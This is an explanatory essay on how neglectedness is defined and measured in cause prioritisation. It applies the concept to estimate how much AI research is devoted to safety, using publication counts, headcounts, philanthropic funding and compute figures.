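# Neglected questions inside well-funded fields: the case of AI safety within AI research

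## How neglectedness is defined and measured

Neglectedness measures how little effort a problem already receives, whether in people, money or computing power. Foundations and career advisers combine it with estimates of how important and how solvable the problem is to decide where one more grant or one more person would do the most good. The idea is fairly simple to apply to a problem that stands alone, but harder to apply to a small question inside a large, well-funded field, because the field can have plenty of people even when few of them work on that question.

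Artificial intelligence is the usual example of a well-funded field with neglected questions. AI researchers build and study computer systems that can write software, prove theorems or hold a conversation, and companies, governments and universities fund this work heavily. AI safety research is meant to prevent those systems from causing harm, for instance by checking whether a model deceives its users. Researchers define safety research in different ways, so any count of it needs to specify a definition.

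### Why past effort matters

*A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), an early guide by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, gives the example of a charity that hands out mosquito nets. The first nets go to the places where malaria is worst, and they prevent a lot of illness. Once those places have enough nets, additional money buys nets for people at lower risk. Eventually almost everyone has a net, and another would prevent very little illness.

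Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. Each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before, largely because people take the best opportunities first. This seems to hold for research too. The Oxford researcher Cotton-Barratt (2016) said in a talk that the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) matters much more than the 101st.

A donor or job-seeker wants to know the marginal value of effort, meaning the good that the next unit will do, rather than the average over all the units so far. A bed-net programme may have done a lot of good per net on average in a district where the next net will do nothing. The same distinction explains the claim that climate change may not be a high priority. Cotton-Barratt distinguished two meanings of "priority": how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and how much good a little extra spending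 would do now. Climate change could rank near the top in the first sense and lower in the second, because it already gets a lot of attention.

### From a rule of thumb to a formula

Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out an informal version of the method that involved no arithmetic. GiveWell was then building up GiveWell Labs, a project to find promising causes for large donors (it later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving). In a post that May, GiveWell (2013) listed the questions its staff would ask about each candidate cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. They were looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. By December, 80,000 Hours had turned GiveWell Labs' labels "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded"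 into a checklist. People now mostly call the method the ITN framework, for importance, tractability and neglectedness.

The formal version started from a narrower question. In a 2014 essay on research problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt considered whether to spend an extra dollar on a problem today or save it for a year and then spend it with the interest. Let *z* be everything that people have spent on the problem so far. He assumed that the extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, spending the dollar now is worth *kB*/*z*, which one can compare with the interest. He then noticed that this expression contains the three factors of the informal method, with *B* as the problem's importance, *k* as its tractability and 1/*z* as its neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce them,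 and he took the match as some evidence that the informal method was sound. The evidence is limited because *z* enters the result through his assumption about the chance of success, and a reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to be impressed by the match.

The percentages came later. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), credits them to his work of late 2014, although the essay itself does not yet contain them. They appear in the quantitative method that 80,000 Hours first published in 2016. When 80,000 Hours revised that method, it replaced a loose score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Each factor is now a ratio:

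- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in effort
- Neglectedness = % increase in effort / extra unit of effort

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in effort", leaving good done / extra unit of effort, which is the marginal value. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that this involves little mathematics, since it just multiplies the desired quantity by terms that cancel out. It is useful because the factors are easier to estimate separately than the marginal value is to estimate directly. Neglectedness is the easiest to estimate, because one extra person in a group of *W* people raises effort by 100/*W* percent, whatever the problem is.

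Neglectedness may also affect a problem's priority more than tractability does. In the 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt argued that when a problem might be easy or extremely hard, tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work a solution could take, which changes slowly. Tractability would therefore rarely change the estimate by more than a factor of about ten, unless a solution is impossible or clearly a long way off. Differences in how much effort problems already receive are often much larger. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold.

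Gaps like that affect the rankings. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 ranking put risks from AI first among ten areas and rated work on them over a thousand times more promising than work on health in the developing world, which came last. That figure rests on the organisation's own assumptions about what matters, which readers could change in a quiz.

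### One more researcher

A hypothetical example shows how the ratios behave. Suppose that completely solving either of two problems would do a million units of good, so each percentage point solved does 10,000 units. For both problems, 1% more effort solves another 0.05 percentage points. The only difference is that 100 researchers work on the first problem and 10,000 on the second.

| | Problem with 100 researchers | Problem with 10,000 researchers |
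|---|---|---|
| Good done per percentage point solved | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Percentage points solved per 1% more effort | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Increase in effort from one more researcher | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good done by one more researcher | 500 | 5 |

The newcomer does a hundred times as much good on the first problem, entirely because fewer people work on it. For the newcomer to do as much good on the crowded problem, that problem would have to be a hundred times as important, a hundred times as tractable, or ten times as important and ten times as tractable.

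If the 0.05 figure holds from the first researcher onward, progress follows the logarithm of effort, a pattern that Cotton-Barratt expects in fields made up of many disparate problems. The group of 10,000 has then solved about 46% of its problem, and the group of 100 about 23%. The larger group has done twice as much good in total, although its next recruit will do a hundredth as much as the smaller group's next recruit.

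The result depends on diminishing returns, as MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. Suppose every researcher in the example instead solved 0.005 percentage points of the problem, however many colleagues they had. On the small problem, 1% more effort would be one person, who would solve 0.005 points. On the large problem it would be 100 people, who would solve 0.5. Tractability would then be a hundred times higher on the large problem, which would exactly cancel its lower neglectedness, and one more researcher would do 50 units of good on either. MacAskill and colleagues suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which can handle such cases because it compares progress at the current margin with average progress over the whole problem. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm, but allows that returns might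 increase at very small scales.

### What counts as effort

80,000 Hours scores a problem's neglectedness on yearly spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and each factor of ten changes the score by two points. If the three measures disagree, it uses the one showing the most effort, so a problem with 1,000 staff and $1 billion a year is scored on its spending. This rule matters for AI because a headcount treats someone with thousands of specialised chips the same as someone with a laptop, even though computing power is a separate and often large cost.

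Papers are an indirect measure of effort because they are its product. Their advantage is that anyone can count them. But companies don't publish all their research, and a paper may take two people a summer or forty people a year. A count of papers is therefore probably a better guide to a topic's share of a field than to the amount of work done on it.

Research can also help solve a problem without aiming to. Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, and most of the progress on ageing has probably come from biomedical research in general. 80,000 Hours once tried to include such contributions when measuring neglectedness, found this impractical, and now counts only the resources that people commit with the intention of solving the problem. It accounts for the other contributions when it estimates tractability, since doubling the intentional effort will solve less of the problem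 if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches.

A count must also cover a stated period. Most published figures are yearly, but the argument from diminishing returns is about accumulated effort, because returns fall as the easy opportunities are used up. Cotton-Barratt's simplest formula divides by the total to date, and his second, for problems that other people are also funding, divides by current yearly spending. He applied the second to nuclear fusion, using rough guesses of $5 billion a year in spending, a solution worth $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the total reaches a hundred times today's. On those guesses, each extra dollar would produce about $22 of benefit to society.

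If spending grows at a steady rate, accumulated spending can be calculated from yearly spending. By his formula, a field growing at 3% a year has accumulated about 34 times its current yearly spending, compared with five times at 25% a year and twice for a field that doubles every year. With the same budget today, the field growing at 3% therefore has almost seven times as much work behind it as the one growing at 25%. Measuring only yearly spending makes a young, fast-growing field look more crowded than its history justifies. Expected growth also favors starting early, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for working on risks early partly because more people are likely to join later.

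Neglectedness here is a quantity, but the everyday word implies that someone ought to have been paying attention, which is why Cotton-Barratt preferred "uncrowdedness". Published definitions also differ. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) lists three: that more resources would lead to more promising work, that you care about the cause much more than society does, and the plain count of people or dollars. The first is already close to a judgement of marginal value. Only the plain count fits the formula, but a very low count does not by itself justify more work on a problem, as with perpetual motion machines, which almost nobody works on or should work on.

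By the figures in Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets roughly a hundred times as much research money, or about twelve times as much per death. That is a good reason to look hard at tuberculosis, but where the next dollar should go also depends on what researchers could do with it. Coefficient Giving now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago, and will fund work in a crowded area if the area is important enough.

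Calculating any of the three ratios also requires defining "the problem", which means deciding what would count as solving it, what the percentage solved is a percentage of, and whose work belongs in the total. In 2013, GiveWell defined a cause partly by its people, as a set of problems whose workers are likely to interact and that take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. Both AI research as a whole and AI safety might meet that definition. 80,000 Hours instead asks its readers to specify the scope of a problem first (for global health, which diseases and which countries) and then use the same scope for importance and neglectedness. If the 100 researchers in the example were a group inside the 10,000, a newcomer to the group would raise effort by 1% relative to the group or 0.01% relative to the whole field. Dividing the importance of the whole field by the headcount of the group could therefore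 overstate the newcomer's value a hundredfold.

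## The claim that a narrow question can be neglected inside a well-funded field

Effective Thesis helps university students choose research topics that could do a lot of good. *Finding an impactful research direction* tells students that if an area is very well funded and many people already work in it, they will probably have more impact elsewhere, unless they have a very novel approach. A computer science student who took this advice literally would avoid artificial intelligence.

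But Effective Thesis also features AI safety on its home page as one of four research areas, alongside global health, animal welfare and biosecurity. Its profile *Human-aligned artificial intelligence*, last updated in January 2023, describes work on preventing an AI catastrophe as very neglected. It cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that the world spends 1,000 times as much on speeding up transformative AI as on reducing its risks. Transformative AI means AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

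These two pieces of advice are consistent only if the "area" that a student should check for crowding is smaller than AI research. If she went by the budget of the whole field, a student with ordinary methods would give up a question that hardly anyone studies, and the exception for novel approaches wouldn't apply to her.

### The argument in premises

The case for looking at the smaller area has three premises and a conclusion:

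1. What matters is the value of the next unit of effort where someone actually spends it.
2. Most effort in the broad field does not advance the narrow question.
3. The narrow question holds a larger share of the value at stake than of the effort.
4. So the field's total funding is no reason to avoid the question.

The fact that a narrow question can be neglected inside a well-funded field only removes the objection that the field's budget already covers it. There might still be no way to make progress on the question, which would be a reason to avoid it whatever the field's budget.

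The premise about shares is needed because the size of the whole field can be a good guide to how much good a newcomer does, even if she works only on one question and the rest of the field does nothing for it. Take the earlier example of 10,000 researchers, where one more does 5 units of good, and suppose that the field is made up of many questions, each as tractable as the whole. A newcomer who splits her time in the same proportions as the field still does 5 units. Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 researchers, or 1%, work on one question. If that question also holds 1% of the value, a newcomer who works only on it does 5 units as well, so the field's headcount is a good guide. If it holds 20% of the value, she does 100 units. If it holds 0.1%, she does half a unit, which is less than the 5 she would do on average by joining a randomly chosen researcher in the field.

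On these assumptions, her advantage over the average newcomer is the question's share of the field's value divided by its share of the field's effort. The field's total misleads her only when these shares differ.

Later findings could undermine the argument at several points. The value of effort on the question is a poor guide if people can't add effort to it. For example, a donor might give money to a department that spends it however it likes, or an employer might move someone off the question for each new recruit who joins. Evidence that this happens often, such as data on what other funders do after a large grant, would refute the premise about the next unit of effort.

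Evidence of large spillovers would refute the premise that most of the field's work does nothing for the question. Spillovers are progress that comes from work people do for other purposes, as when general biomedical research advances the study of ageing. If ordinary work to make AI systems more capable also made them much safer, a good part of the field's budget would count as effort on safety.

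The claim about shares fails in a world where funders already put each dollar where it does the most good. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* describes such a world, in which funders move money from causes with a lower marginal impact to causes with a higher one until an extra dollar does the same good in every funded cause. A donor then learns nothing from a small budget about where to give. Causes with no funding are the worst choices, because funders have passed over them for good reason. The post treats this as an extreme case, but a field could come close enough to it that a small share of the effort would be unremarkable.

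Whether safety is neglected in this sense also depends on how much is at stake. If safety gets about a thousandth of the money, it is neglected only if it holds more than about a thousandth of the value. Effective Thesis cites a 2022 survey in which a majority of experts saw at least a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad, and 48% saw at least a 10% chance. Anyone who finds those answers credible will probably think that safety holds well over a thousandth of the value. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero can accept the spending figure and still deny that safety is neglected.

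### Problems and solutions

80,000 Hours measures how neglected a problem is by asking how many people or dollars are going towards it. Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn Ace argued in a 2023 EA Forum post, *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, for asking how many are going towards a particular solution.

80,000 Hours explains neglectedness with the mass immunisation of children, which works extremely well but is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. Linsefors and Ace took this as their first example and pointed out that immunisation is a solution, while the problem is disease. They imagined a world in which charities spend just as much on disease, but on less effective measures. Disease would be no more neglected there than it is here, so a donor who looked only at the problem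 would fund something else, even though vaccination would be an excellent thing to fund.

They also used the example of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes to helping people survive one. The organisation ALLFED tries to do this by researching foods that don't depend on sunlight. Linsefors and Ace argued that this work would save many people from starving if a nuclear winter came. John Salter replied in the comments that making nuclear war less likely also makes ALLFED's work less valuable, because the world is less likely to need it. He is right, so a donor judging one part of a field still has to watch what happens in the rest of it.

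Linsefors and Ace's rainforest example was wrong. They described preserving rainforests as one of the most effective responses to climate change and said that only a lonely few organisations worked on it. A commenter with the username jackva replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy gets as much money as natural solutions do. People who know of only a few organisations in one part of a large field can easily assume there are few others, which they can check by counting the organisations that work on it.

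Any estimate of spending on AI safety depends on whose work it includes. Another commenter, Arepo, noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022 and was fairly keen not to end the world, so all of that could be viewed as spending on AI safety. Programmers do spend their working lives trying to get code to do what they want. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that the world spent a few hundred million dollars on AI safety, and that people worried about an AI catastrophe were doing vastly different work from a random sample of Google staff. Arepo agreed that the work was different but saw no reason to presume that the Google staff weren't concerned with safety. That seems fair, because excluding their work requires evidence about what it achieves.

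Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, questioned the line between problems and solutions in his comment on the post. He described problem areas as clusters of solutions, which people group in whatever way suits the decision they are making. 80,000 Hours chooses areas useful for planning a career, while Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, chose areas its grantmakers could usefully specialise in. One can narrow international development to global health, then malaria, then malaria nets, and finally malaria nets in a particular village. People usually call the broad end a problem and the narrow end a solution, but they can draw the line anywhere.

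This makes Linsefors's proposal less of a departure than it seems, since moving from problems to solutions only goes a few steps further down the same sequence. Todd agreed that one can also compare solutions by importance, tractability and neglectedness. He also thought that a great solution in a second-tier area could beat average work in a top one, for instance in a large cause with many neglected parts.

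How narrow a target someone should choose depends on how long the commitment lasts. Todd thought a person could usefully aim at a cause for 5, 10 or even 20 years, but that the most effective solutions would normally change too much over that time. A donor giving money this month can choose a target as narrow as a single village. A first-year undergraduate probably can't plan much more narrowly than "AI safety", because by the time she is a researcher she may be working on questions that nobody has asked yet. Denkenberger, whose work Linsefors and Ace had used as their nuclear winter example, added that different solutions solve different parts of a problem. He would screen options first by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and then estimate cost-effectiveness directly.

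### The triviality objection

If people can draw a field's boundary anywhere, they can make almost anything look neglected. This problem came up in March 2025, when Trevor Levin proposed in *tlevin's Quick takes* to drop neglectedness and assess importance and tractability directly. Part of his evidence was that people had found good opportunities in crowded fields. The world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme had supported Nobel Prize-winning work on computational protein design. In US politics, effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing that outcompeted established organisations.

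Michael Dickens answered that "scientific research" was too broad a category. He compared the argument to saying that shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters get a lot of money. Karthik Tadepalli argued more generally that every neglected field is a subset of a non-neglected field, so we learn nothing from the fact that great grants have come from some subset of a busy field. Tadepalli was defending neglectedness, which he considers very good for finding the right subset, but his point also applies to the claim about narrow questions. If every neglected topic is part of a crowded field, then finding one there is unsurprising, and anyone can find more by dividing the field more narrowly.

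In the 2023 discussion, Shulman gave the example of a country of a billion people with a uniform cash transfer programme. The transfers in one town of 1,000 people do a millionth as much good as the whole programme and get a millionth of the money. The town is a million times more neglected than the country but a million times less important, so the two factors cancel. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by defining it differently.

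Charities have an obvious motive to call their issue neglected. According to *Everything is neglected*, a post on EA Forum, almost any charity can truthfully say that its issue gets too little money compared with an ideal world, or can compare itself with a richer cause. The post considers the first comparison mostly useless, because total giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades and a charity that raises a dollar is normally taking it from another charity. Comparisons with larger causes appear in AI safety too. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, and compares this with the roughly 3,000–4,000 employees of one environmental group, the Nature Conservancy. The comparison shows how small the number is, but whether it is too small depends on how much is at stake in each case.

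So the claim is informative only if there is evidence that the question holds a larger share of the value than of the effort, and the question's small size can't be that evidence. Tuberculosis meets this condition, at least if deaths are a fair measure of value, because it receives less research spending per death than cancer. Deaths and dollars are counted separately, so dividing medicine into smaller pieces could not by itself have produced the gap. Shulman's town doesn't meet the condition, and neither would a safety topic defined so narrowly that only three researchers work on it.

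The AI examples that people give in conversation are often somewhere in between. In the discussion of Levin's post, a commenter called calebp said that information security in the US government was not very neglected, but that standards for the data centres that train the most advanced language models were. The comment is about more than size if poor security at those data centres would do damage far out of proportion to the small amount of work on the standards. Showing that would require estimating the damage as well as counting the people who work on the standards.

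Even a large gap between the shares isn't enough if other people are about to close it. Tadepalli imagined that many think tanks already planned to poll the public about AI safety and that many funders wanted to pay for it. The polls would be important and tractable, but one more funder's money would achieve nothing, because the polls would happen anyway. Levin had asked what anyone gains by counting the other people who work on a problem, but he partly accepted this point, adding that the chance of someone else solving it did seem quite relevant.

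### Bed nets and the choice of field

A question can pass all these tests and still matter less than the choice of field. Arepo had agreed with Linsefors, citing the origins of effective altruism to argue that global health is not neglected but that malaria nets and treatments for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, are. Shulman disagreed about where the advantage of nets comes from. By his rough figures, giving cash to very poor people through the charity GiveDirectly does about 100 times as much direct good as the same spending by people in rich countries, and bed nets do over 1,000 times as much. Of the three tenfold steps that make up that thousandfold advantage, two come from helping the global poor at all and only one from choosing nets over cash. He attributed much of that last step to the protection nets also give their users' neighbours.

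That last step has since become smaller. GiveWell (2024) announced that GiveDirectly's main cash programme was 3 to 4 times as cost-effective as it had previously estimated, and GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* puts it at around 30–40% of the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grant. If that grant is about as good as bed nets, choosing nets over cash multiplies a donor's impact by about three, rather than the ten Shulman assumed. GiveWell revised its estimate because it had formally re-evaluated the evidence for the first time since 2019, not because GiveDirectly had changed how the programme worked. This suggests that estimates of the best option's advantage within a field can change a lot when the evidence is reviewed.

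Broader figures also support Shulman. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), the average health programme in poor countries is about 25 times as cost-effective as the average public health programme in the UK. Even the top 2.5% of the UK programmes produce fewer years of healthy life per pound than the poor-country average. Within an area, 80,000 Hours estimates that the best programmes with measurable effects are usually 3–10 times as cost-effective as the average one. GiveWell's history fits this too. Ian Turner recalled in the comments that it started with several causes, including equality of opportunity in the US, and realised after a few years that only global health and development justified more research.

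Arepo replied that programmes within development also differ enormously, citing a talk in which the philosopher Toby Ord reported a roughly hundredfold difference between bed nets and some other programmes, such as drugs for HIV. Shulman answered that one can make the gap as large as one likes by including bad enough programmes. A charity could spend 99.9% of its money on digging holes and filling them in, and give the other 0.1% to GiveDirectly. He preferred to compare nets with cash, since a donor can always hand over the money.

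How much better the best programmes look depends heavily on the baseline. 80,000 Hours reports on a World Bank comparison of 107 health programmes in poor countries, in which the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median. But the top 2.5% averaged only 11 times the mean, and the mean is what a donor would expect from picking at random. The worst programme is hardly relevant, because few donors would have chosen it.

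80,000 Hours expects the spread in effectiveness within an area to be another 2–10 times larger once it includes work whose effects can't be measured in advance, which includes most research. The choice of question could therefore matter more in AI than the choice of programme does in global health, although 80,000 Hours says it is hard to know how well its results apply to areas without data.

Shulman's argument is consistent with the claim about narrow questions, because he called helping the global poor neglected on the grounds that it is a small part of something much larger. Aid comes to about $200 billion a year, much of it for political purposes, in a world economy of over $100 trillion where rich countries spend many trillions on cash transfers at home. Arepo thought that if $200 billion a year counted as neglected, the term needed serious refinement. Either way, the largest gain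 in this example came from a very broad choice, between helping people in rich countries and helping people in poor ones. Choosing nets over cash added less, and narrowing the choice further to nets in one particular village might add nothing.

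## How much of AI research is AI safety research

Estimates of AI safety's share of AI work range from well under 1% to about 8%, depending on whether one counts money, computing power or papers, and on which work one calls safety research. Almost every measure of the field's size has grown quickly since the 2010s, when estimates put it at fewer than 100 people and under $50 million a year. Both figures are now too low by more than a factor of ten.

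### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI publications worldwide. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 315% over the period, and researchers cited these articles about twice as often as the average AI article.

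ETO deliberately used a broad definition of safety research. To qualify, an article must focus on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. The definition includes work on bias, on explaining a model's decisions, and on keeping a system reliable when its data are noisy. It excludes most privacy research, and ETO considers public policy papers less likely to qualify, even when they discuss AI safety.

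To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO's staff first labelled a sample by hand. They then looked for simple rules, such as the presence of certain keywords, that picked out safety articles in that sample, and kept the rules for which at least 74% of the flagged articles were about safety. They used those rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on it. The count covers only articles with an English title or abstract, so it omits work published solely in Chinese. It also omits research that companies don't publish. ETO calls its figures estimates and warns that readers concerned with longer-term dangers may have a different body of research in mind. That research probably makes up less than 2% of AI research.

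A 2026 study used a narrower definition of AI safety and a smaller set of papers. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the second and third classes.

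The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety research. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999 between those years, even though the study came out before the 2026 NeurIPS. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) was the largest safety subject over the whole period.

The rest of the field grew too. The published shares imply that these conferences accepted roughly 3,000 papers in 2019 and 12,000 in 2026, so the number of papers on other subjects rose from about 3,000 to about 11,000. Safety's share rose about 25-fold, but other subjects still added about eight times as many papers as safety.

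Safety research is also very young. About 43% of the safety papers in the study date from 2026, so the accumulated total is only 2.3 times that year's output. This ratio is close to what Cotton-Barratt's formula gives for a field that doubles every year, so counting only the 2026 papers makes safety look more crowded than it is.

The study also searched the full texts of the safety papers for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgment. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a backer. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one. The dedicated organisations therefore publish far more than they used to, but most of the growth comes from researchers outside them. The study estimates that its search missed around 10% of affiliations, which would add fewer than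 20 papers to the 150. The error could be larger if the list of organisations left out many.

There are other reasons to treat the 8.3% figure with some caution. The study covers only three conferences, so it misses workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. This makes it better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the whole safety field. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects is also fuzzy, as the study acknowledges. Nor does the study score how relevant each paper was to an AI catastrophe, because language models judge this poorly and people disagree about it.

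The unclear boundary between safety research and other AI research should affect the trend less than the level, since the same model applied the same instructions to every year. But the trend could still be overstated. As safety became more respectable, researchers had more reason to describe ordinary work in its vocabulary, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would count some of that work as safety research. This could explain some of the 25-fold rise, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

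Conference papers contain little information about the companies that build the most advanced models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers three of these companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title alone how likely the item was to be about safety. The estimated share of safety research fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. It rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

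Readers found two serious problems with the analysis. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program didn't search, which could account for at least part of the decline. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. The other problem is harder to fix. Another commenter said that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many are still good about publishing safety work that is commercially useful. If so, safety's share of a company's publications can change a great deal even if every researcher there keeps working on the same things. Finke had already called the link between the data and the real question dubious, and the comments are good reason to agree.

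### People

The best-known headcount comes from lists of organisations. Its compiler estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 2025 update estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

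For the update, the compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety. The resulting list has 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. The estimates for individual organisations are often rough. Anthropic is listed with 40 technical staff, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. Apart Research is in the technical table twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

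A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that this was a count of people at AI safety organisations. It left out academics who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such a group, and he thought it also missed many Chinese institutes. The count gave his own centre 10 people, but he would have said 18. The compiler accepted the main point. Some figures were also too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 people, but someone there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was specifically relevant to advanced AI.

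The conference papers suggest that the first objection matters more. If each of the 999 safety papers from 2026 had four authors, and each author appeared on two of them, then about 2,000 people wrote safety papers for just two conferences, more than three times the technical headcount of a year earlier. Many of them surely spend only part of their time on safety. Even so, this fits better with the 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand people working on major AI risks. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, gives both figures and takes the difference as a sign that the lower one misses researchers inside AI companies and universities.

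These totals probably overstate the field's growth. An increase from 400 people to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but the compiler's own curve for technical staff, fitted to the years since 2010, rises by 21% a year. The non-technical count rose more, from 100 to 500. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 people on the 2025 non-technical list. Some of those organisations will have hired since 2022, but part of the rise is probably due to the 2025 list including organisations that the earlier count missed.

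The 2025 figure may also be well out of date. One forecast is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the total 2025 headcount, though it is unclear how many of them will find full-time work in the field.

### Money

Philanthropic funding has grown faster than the headcount. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend).

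These are commitments, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 may pay for research over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks 13 funders for grant seekers and prospective donors. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

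The 2026 total also includes targets and guesses. Manifund lists $200 million for the adviser Longview Philanthropy, based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. It estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. Using $130 million for the foundation and Longview's 2025 figure of $60 million would lower the total to about $1.6 billion, still nearly three times the 2025 total.

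It is hard to work out how much even a single funder spends on AI safety. Manifund records $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the foundation's own figure is $351 million. The difference arises because Manifund adds together two of the foundation's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's spending is even harder to classify. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports a plan to invest at least $1 billion during the year, but that also covers disease research, jobs and community programmes. Even the resilience programme includes the safety of young users and preparation for natural epidemics. In 2024 the foundation gave away only about $7.6 million, of which roughly $2 million went to two AI safety grants.

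Government spending is less well documented. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so only part of this is public money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. The 2025 headcount lists 75 people at the UK institute and 50 at the European AI Office. A full total would include these agencies' budgets and would therefore be higher than Manifund's.

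Company budgets could raise safety's share of AI research much further. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, but it did acknowledge that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

The closest thing to a budget figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one July week went to safety work. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research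 depends more on people than on computing power. The figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, which presumably covers serving customers as well as research. If a fifth of that went to research and development, and the July week was typical, Anthropic spent roughly $110 million on computing for safety in those six months. If half did, the figure was roughly $270 million. Either amount would put Anthropic among the largest funders on Manifund's list, before counting salaries.

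Donations from people at AI companies could eventually exceed all of this. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity.

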